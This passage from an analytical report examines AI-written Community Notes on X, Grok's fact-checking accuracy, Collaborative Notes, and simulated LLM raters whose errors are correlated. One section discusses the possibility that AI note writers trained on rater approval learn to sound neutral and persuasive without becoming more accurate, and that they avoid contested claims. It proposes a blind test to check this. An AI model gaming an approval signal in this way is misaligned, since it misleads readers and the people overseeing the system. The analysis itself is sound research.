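Li and Bakker's raw figures have the opposite problem, because their AI notes arrived late. The AI writer could not start until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. Laprevotte calculates that a note with 22 ratings needs average leftover support of 0.56 to appear, while a note with 51 needs only 0.47, because X's formula penalises notes with few ratings.

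To remove the effect of timing, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. In 21,978 cases, one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were the same in 71.0% of these cases, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%. These are the fairest comparisons available, and they suggest that raters consider the two kinds of note nearly equal. However, raters could see which notes AI had written, which may have biased their ratings in either direction.

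Purnell prefers the verdict success rate, the share of notes with a verdict that were rated helpful. It was 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people. He applies these rates to 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings for a verdict and projects that about 6,200 of them would have appeared if more people had rated them. This is probably far too optimistic. A note can collect dozens of ratings and still get no verdict, and his measure leaves out these notes. Notes that attract few ratings may also be less convincing than those that got a verdict.

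### Who likes AI notes, and on which subjects

In Li and Bakker's data, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave AI notes higher average ratings than human notes. On X's scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 on the left and in the centre, where human notes averaged about 0.79 among centrist raters, but only about 0.01 on the right. Since X requires support from both sides, higher ratings from the left and centre alone do little to get a note shown.

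The AI writer's advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. It had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated images and other AI content. Li and Bakker point out that their program had no special tools for checking such content, such as reverse image search or SynthID, Google's system for marking AI output. The Community Writer's screenshot comparison may help with old footage passed off as new, but not with an image that has no original to find.

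Both studies also recorded the reasons people gave when they criticised a note. The table shows how often critics ticked each reason.

| Reason | Purnell: AI | Purnell: human | Li and Bakker: AI | Li and Bakker: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note not needed | 50.6% | 42.4% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 31.9% | 31.6% | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Opinion or speculation | 28.4% | 39.2% | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Argumentative or biased | 21.2% | 33.3% | 15.4% | 22.3% |

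The two studies had very similar results even though they covered different notes. Critics found AI notes more neutral than human notes but more often unnecessary. AI writers tend to take posts literally. In one of Purnell's examples, a note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. In another, a note established that a public figure had been at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there. Young's bot had a similar problem, and he added a filter for rhetorical posts and satire.

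Unnecessary notes use up raters' time. Purnell counted 277,282 ratings in which the rater called an AI note unneeded. At his estimate of 90 seconds per rating, that is about 6,900 hours of volunteer work.

AI notes also rely more on professional journalism than human notes do. In Li and Bakker's sample, 7.7% of AI notes cited Reuters, compared with 1.6% of human notes, and 3.9% cited Snopes, compared with 0.7%. Human notes were far more likely to cite other posts on X (18.7% against 4.2%). The websites cited in AI notes had somewhat higher independent ratings. Relying on professional journalism is good for quality, but it means a shrinking fact-checking industry could hurt AI notes more than volunteers' notes.

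### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which AI drafts and people improve. A contributor's request for a note now also starts a Collaborative Note, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Grok writes the first version, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the system decides whether a new version is a real improvement. Only contributors with a strong record as note writers can start one.

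De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. About 40% of people's suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note at all. Nearly half offered nothing verifiable. Grok was most likely to adopt criticisms of sources (37.7%) and suggestions about wording (31.3%), but it adopted 1.2% of suggestions that expressed a personal value judgement. It also rarely acted on the 4.8% of suggestions that objected to the use of AI.

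Final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts, and notes with seven or more versions improved most. A revision that incorporated a challenge to the note's main claim was associated with a score increase of about 0.085, which is substantial relative to X's threshold of 0.40. Suggestions from people at the political extremes were associated with smaller gains.

This evidence that feedback helps is good but not conclusive. X is more likely to replace poorly rated versions than well-rated ones, and a version that scored badly by chance will tend to be followed by one that scores better. The raters also change between versions, as only 40.9% of those who rated a first version also rated the second.

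Despite these improvements, X showed only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. Counting posts instead of versions could raise the figure to about 3% at most. The main reason seems to be a lack of ratings. Even when De and colleagues combined all its versions, the median Collaborative Note had five raters, while the median human note had 23. Five ratings are normally too few for a note to pass X's main formula.

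Each revision makes the problem worse, because X treats every version as a new note that starts with no ratings. De and colleagues recommend carrying ratings forward. X could use ratings from people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed. It could also invite earlier raters back and tell them they don't have to write suggestions.

Collaborative Notes may be worthwhile even with a low success rate if they reach neglected posts. Of the posts with a Collaborative Note, 76.5% had no other proposed note.

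### Fresh events and closed websites

An AI writer can find and summarise published evidence quickly, but there is often none yet for a new rumour. DiResta ran into this problem when she built her note writer for the 2026 midterms. The program looked for requests about elections, searched for evidence and drafted corrections, which she approved before submitting. It could easily check a claim about when polling places close. A video of a ballot worker doing something odd was much harder, because someone with local knowledge had to explain what had happened, and the officials who know are busy running the election that day.

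Even when officials have answered a rumour, an AI note writer may not be able to read the answer. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, as do social networks. A person can open an election office's Facebook post, but DiResta's bot had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to report it. Websites could partly solve this by letting AI note writers in, or election offices could publish corrections in a form that programs can read.

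AI note writers can also make mistakes when evidence is thin. CJR's article on X's AI fact-checkers gives the example of the false note on MSNBC's protest video, described earlier.

Faster drafting shortens only the time before a note is submitted. Purnell found that notes then took about six hours to get a verdict, whether AI (a median of 6.0 hours) or a person (6.3) had written them. If a program finds a post in the Small feed ten hours after it was posted, its note would therefore appear about 16 hours after the post at best. A note shown that late prevents only about half as many reposts as one shown within 12 hours, according to Slaughter and colleagues' figures.

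Better drafting also cannot settle a political dispute. AI and human writers both submitted corrections to the false vote-count rumour in Los Angeles, but X showed none of them. On politics in general, though, AI writers have done better than people. Purnell found that X showed 15.8% of AI writers' political notes and 5.7% of human ones, though this comparison is also limited by differences in which posts they covered.

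Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. The interviewees thought that crowd-written notes and AI note writers could complement professional work but not replace it.

### Whether AI writers learn accuracy or persuasion

X rewards AI writers when raters approve of their notes, even though approved notes aren't necessarily accurate. The Community Writer is built to win approval at nearly every step. It favours posts that are likely to get a shown note, uses a model trained on what raters liked, discards drafts that raters would probably reject and deletes notes with poor early ratings. The exception is a check that tests the evidence directly by comparing screenshots of the post and its sources.

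Selecting notes for rater approval can make them more or less accurate, depending on how raters react to errors. Suppose a program writes 100 drafts, 10 of them wrong, and submits 18 of the 90 correct ones.

| Share of wrong drafts that pass | Wrong notes submitted | Wrong notes as a share of all submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, because errors put raters off | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| 20%, because raters don't notice errors | 2 | 10% |
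| 30%, because errors make notes more striking | 3 | 14.3% |

Some evidence supports the two worse cases. Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva found that raters preferred notes that exaggerated the consequences of an event. Judging by the reasons critics ticked, AI notes did better than human ones on tone but not on correctness, as you would expect if the programs had learned to sound fair without becoming more reliable. Raters may also trust a note because it links to Reuters, without opening the link.

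Other evidence is more reassuring. Critics called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes, and AI notes had fewer critics. Going by Purnell's figures, roughly 10% of all ratings on AI notes called them incorrect, compared with 11% on human notes. A misleading note would also have to persuade people on both sides, which is harder than persuading one. And when medical experts checked notes about vaccines, nearly all the shown ones were accurate, so raters' approval was a good sign of accuracy at least on that subject. But those notes were written by people who hadn't been trained on millions of ratings. Approval may be a weaker sign of accuracy for notes that a company has optimised to win it.

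Rater approval can also affect which subjects AI writers cover. A model trained on notes that raters approved will tend to avoid posts that raters usually disagree about, such as election rumours. Its notes could all be accurate while the programme gradually stops covering the most contested claims.

X's system already produces the notes needed to test whether training on ratings improves accuracy. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer may submit a note from the general Grok model alongside one from CN Grok, the version trained on what raters liked. Fact-checkers could grade both notes without knowing which model wrote them. If CN Grok's notes got higher ratings but contained just as many errors, the extra training would have made them more persuasive but not more accurate.

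## Can an AI model do the checking without a crowd?

X's chatbot, Grok, answers questions about far more posts than Community Notes covers, and in the latest comparison it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The evidence for replacing human raters with AI is much weaker. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a large group of them judges little better than a single copy.

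### Asking Grok under a post

Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and a similar bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans.

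Grok's answers usually reach hardly anyone besides the person who asked. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) studied 41,735 English exchanges with Grok from autumn 2025, 21.7% of which involved fact-checking. Half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. Across all languages, Grok answered only about 62% of the posts that tagged it.

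In *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) compared Grok with Community Notes on the same posts. They sampled 10% of requests with phrases such as "is this true" from January and February 2026, which led to 29,294 posts.

| | Grok's reply | Community Note |
|---|---|---|
| Posts covered | At least 83% | 3.3% had a shown note |
| Typical delay | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok |
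| Who sees it | Mostly the person who asked | Everyone who sees the post from then on |
| Can confirm that a post is accurate | Yes | No |

The coverage figures are biased in Grok's favour, because the sample contains only posts that someone had asked Grok about. Its speed advantage is also smaller than it looks, because people often ask late. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that in spring 2025 the median request to verify a post came six hours after the post.

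Among posts that received a clear verdict, Grok rated 51.4% true, so about half of users' doubts concerned posts that were probably accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, and 60.6% of the ratings on those notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that criticised posts. X's rules prevented all the notes defending posts from appearing.

### How often the verdicts are right

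Renault and colleagues first compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The gap nearly disappeared in a September 2026 version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite. On 188 posts that three professionals rated, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. That difference could easily be chance. Grok 3 dates from 2025, and X has since moved to newer versions, which may well do better.

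Grok also usually agrees with the notes that raters approve. Wack and Warren's figures imply that when a post had a shown note and Grok gave a clear verdict, that verdict was "false" about 80% of the time. In 37.4% of the remaining cases, the note added context or corrected a detail without disputing the post's main claim, so Grok and the note contradicted each other on roughly one post in eight. Grok could seldom have copied a displayed note, because only 5.7% of the shown notes had appeared before the first request to Grok.

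To check Grok's verdicts, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity's model. It agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones, excluding posts it could not resolve. This agreement is reassuring, but both models search the same web and could be wrong for the same reason. In Renault and colleagues' 2025 data, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time and opposite verdicts 13.6% of the time.

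Chatbots seem least reliable on images and recent news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described this problem in June 2025, when AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled war pictures were spreading on X. More than a year later, ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that Grok still sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material about the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. At other times it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language service Factnameh. A chatbot that relies on fact-checkers' articles would probably become less accurate if fact-checkers stopped publishing.

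Missing sources are another weakness. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample linked to a source or named one, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. A reader can check a note by opening its link, but has no easy way to check an answer that gives only a vague reference.

Other chatbots also made many errors. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, on ten false claims spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The error rate for ordinary posts could be different, because NewsGuard chose only false claims on controversial subjects.

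Results also depend on how testers reach a model. Full Fact found errors when it queried ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models through their developer interfaces. Google replied that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. By contrast, Renault and colleagues found that the developer versions of Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did.

Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* advises against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story, but says that its assessments may be more right than wrong over many posts. A researcher estimating how much misinformation is circulating can tolerate some errors, but a platform labeling a particular post needs that verdict to be right.

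### Did Grok draw people away from Community Notes?

Community Notes became less active after Grok began replying to posts in March 2025. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the previous three months to project activity without Grok. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes and suggest that chatbots may be replacing Community Notes, though they say their data cannot show that Grok caused the drop.

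A projection like this attributes every change after March 2025 to Grok. But new note writers were already leaving faster than earlier ones had, and in May, within the same three months, X accidentally failed to display notes, which sharply cut the number of contributors. The baseline is also short and covers a change of US president, which may have raised activity above its usual level.

Data on individual posts give little sign that people are using Grok instead of Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues linked 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about to the Community Notes records. Posts with more requests were neither more nor less likely to receive a shown note, once the researchers accounted for topic, popularity and other features. But every post in the sample had at least one request, so the study could not compare them with posts that nobody had asked about. It would also miss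 contributors who gave up on Community Notes altogether.

A better test would compare similar posts on which Grok did and did not reply. If Grok left some requests unanswered for reasons unrelated to the post, such as heavy traffic, and the posts it answered received fewer notes, that would be good evidence that its replies discourage people from writing notes.

### A crowd made of one model

The other way to do without a crowd is to have AI models rate posts or notes as people do. Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, repeated an earlier crowd experiment with simulated raters. They gave each of 50 agents the profile of a real participant, including age, education, party and views on issues such as a border wall. For each statement, an agent chose one web page from a prepared list as evidence, read a summary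 of it and judged whether the statement was true. Ten agents judged each of 70 statements from 2022, half of them true and half false according to experts.

The researchers ran the experiment with three small models from 2023 and 2024. The table compares the accuracy of a single rater, calculated from the paper's figures for men and women, with that of ten raters averaged together. The last two columns show how much the raters agreed (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) and how much they would have agreed if their mistakes had been independent.

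| Raters | One rater correct | Ten averaged | Actual agreement | Agreement if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 93% | 96% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 | 88% | 89% | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 88% | 90% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| People | 72% | 89% | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The last column gives the expected agreement between two raters who are each right with probability *p*. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) if their mistakes are independent. With equal numbers of true and false statements, raters who guessed would disagree half the time. Dividing 2*p*(1 − *p*) by one half and subtracting the result from 1 gives an expected agreement of 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*).

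People agreed with each other about as much as this formula predicts, so their mistakes were largely independent, and averaging ten people's judgments raised accuracy by 17 points. The agents agreed far more than it predicts because they tended to get the same statements wrong, and averaging raised their accuracy by only one to three points. The majority of ten Gemma agents was wrong on eight of 70 statements, but would have been wrong on only about one in 450 if the agents had erred independently.

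Larger groups would hardly help. By the averaging formula used earlier for lay raters, the average score of a hundred raters whose scores correlate at 0.93 has a variance 93% as large as a single rater's, so almost none of the error cancels. For a hundred people whose scores correlate at 0.15, the figure is about 16%. Copies of a model are trained on the same data and often get the same search results, so if one copy rates a false claim as true, the rest usually will too.

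Giving the agents different profiles did not solve the problem, because their accuracy barely varied with the age, education or party they were told to adopt. Costabile and colleagues present this consistency as a sign of impartiality, but raters who all share one bias would be just as consistent. The paper also lists the consistency as a limitation, because the agents may be too consistent to stand in for a crowd.

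The agents' high accuracy was also partly due to people. Participants in the original experiment had found the web pages that the agents chose from, and the models were released one to two years after the statements were made, so their training data may have included the published fact-checks. However, these models were small even when new, and current ones are much more capable. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but copies of it can still make the same mistakes as each other.

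Later work on other subjects found a similar limit. *CrowdLLM* (2025) simulated people's ratings of how offensive a text is and how difficult a question is, and its accuracy improved little beyond two to four simulated raters. Combining models from different companies that each search for their own evidence should help more than adding copies of one model, although different models may still rely on the same false report.

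### Who should decide what the public sees

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both people and AI should write notes but only people should rate them. X, where three of the authors work on Community Notes, has since adopted this arrangement. The paper argues that the public trusts notes because of who evaluates them, not who writes them. If a model made the final decision, the system could become another form of top-down fact-checking, which many people already distrust.

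Reactions to Grok support the argument about trust. Mei and colleagues found that some users accused it of following Elon Musk's orders, while others thought left-wing ideology or the mainstream media had captured it. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, chatbot fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew which chatbot had produced a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to those from Grok, though not to those from Perplexity.

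Human raters also limit the owner's power. X's own accounts already write more than half of the notes it shows, so if X's model rated them too, one company would control both the writing and the approval. The owner could change which posts carry labels by altering the model's instructions or preferred sources, and the public might not notice. The writing and rating models would probably also share errors, so a rating model built on Grok might accept a bad source for the same reason the writing model chose it.

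Simulated raters would also defeat the purpose of the bridging algorithm. If agents labelled Republican and Democrat run on the same model and give nearly the same answers, their agreement isn't evidence that real Republicans and Democrats would agree.

Human raters provide incomplete protection, however. X writes the scoring formula, sets its thresholds and decides how long to hold a note back. Raters also skip claims that take work to check, and one political camp can block an accurate correction, as happened in the Los Angeles election. A model doesn't get tired of difficult posts and can answer within a minute, while most misleading posts never get a note.

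A model may soon be a better judge than a few hurried volunteers of claims that published evidence already settles, such as an old video presented as new, if it isn't already. Li and Bakker found that AI notes had their largest advantage over human ones on text-only posts, and a smaller one on posts with images or video. But that study measured raters' approval of the notes. There seems to be no published trial in which a current model labelled posts without human approval and professionals then graded a random sample of the labels.

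Speed and human authority can be combined to some extent. Li and colleagues suggest having one model criticise a note while another defends it, so that raters can decide between two arguments instead of researching the claim from scratch. They also suggest software that would attach an approved note to new posts making the same claim, so that raters wouldn't have to judge it again. It is hard to decide which posts are similar enough, and the researchers warn that adding notes where people think they aren't needed could undermine trust in the whole system.
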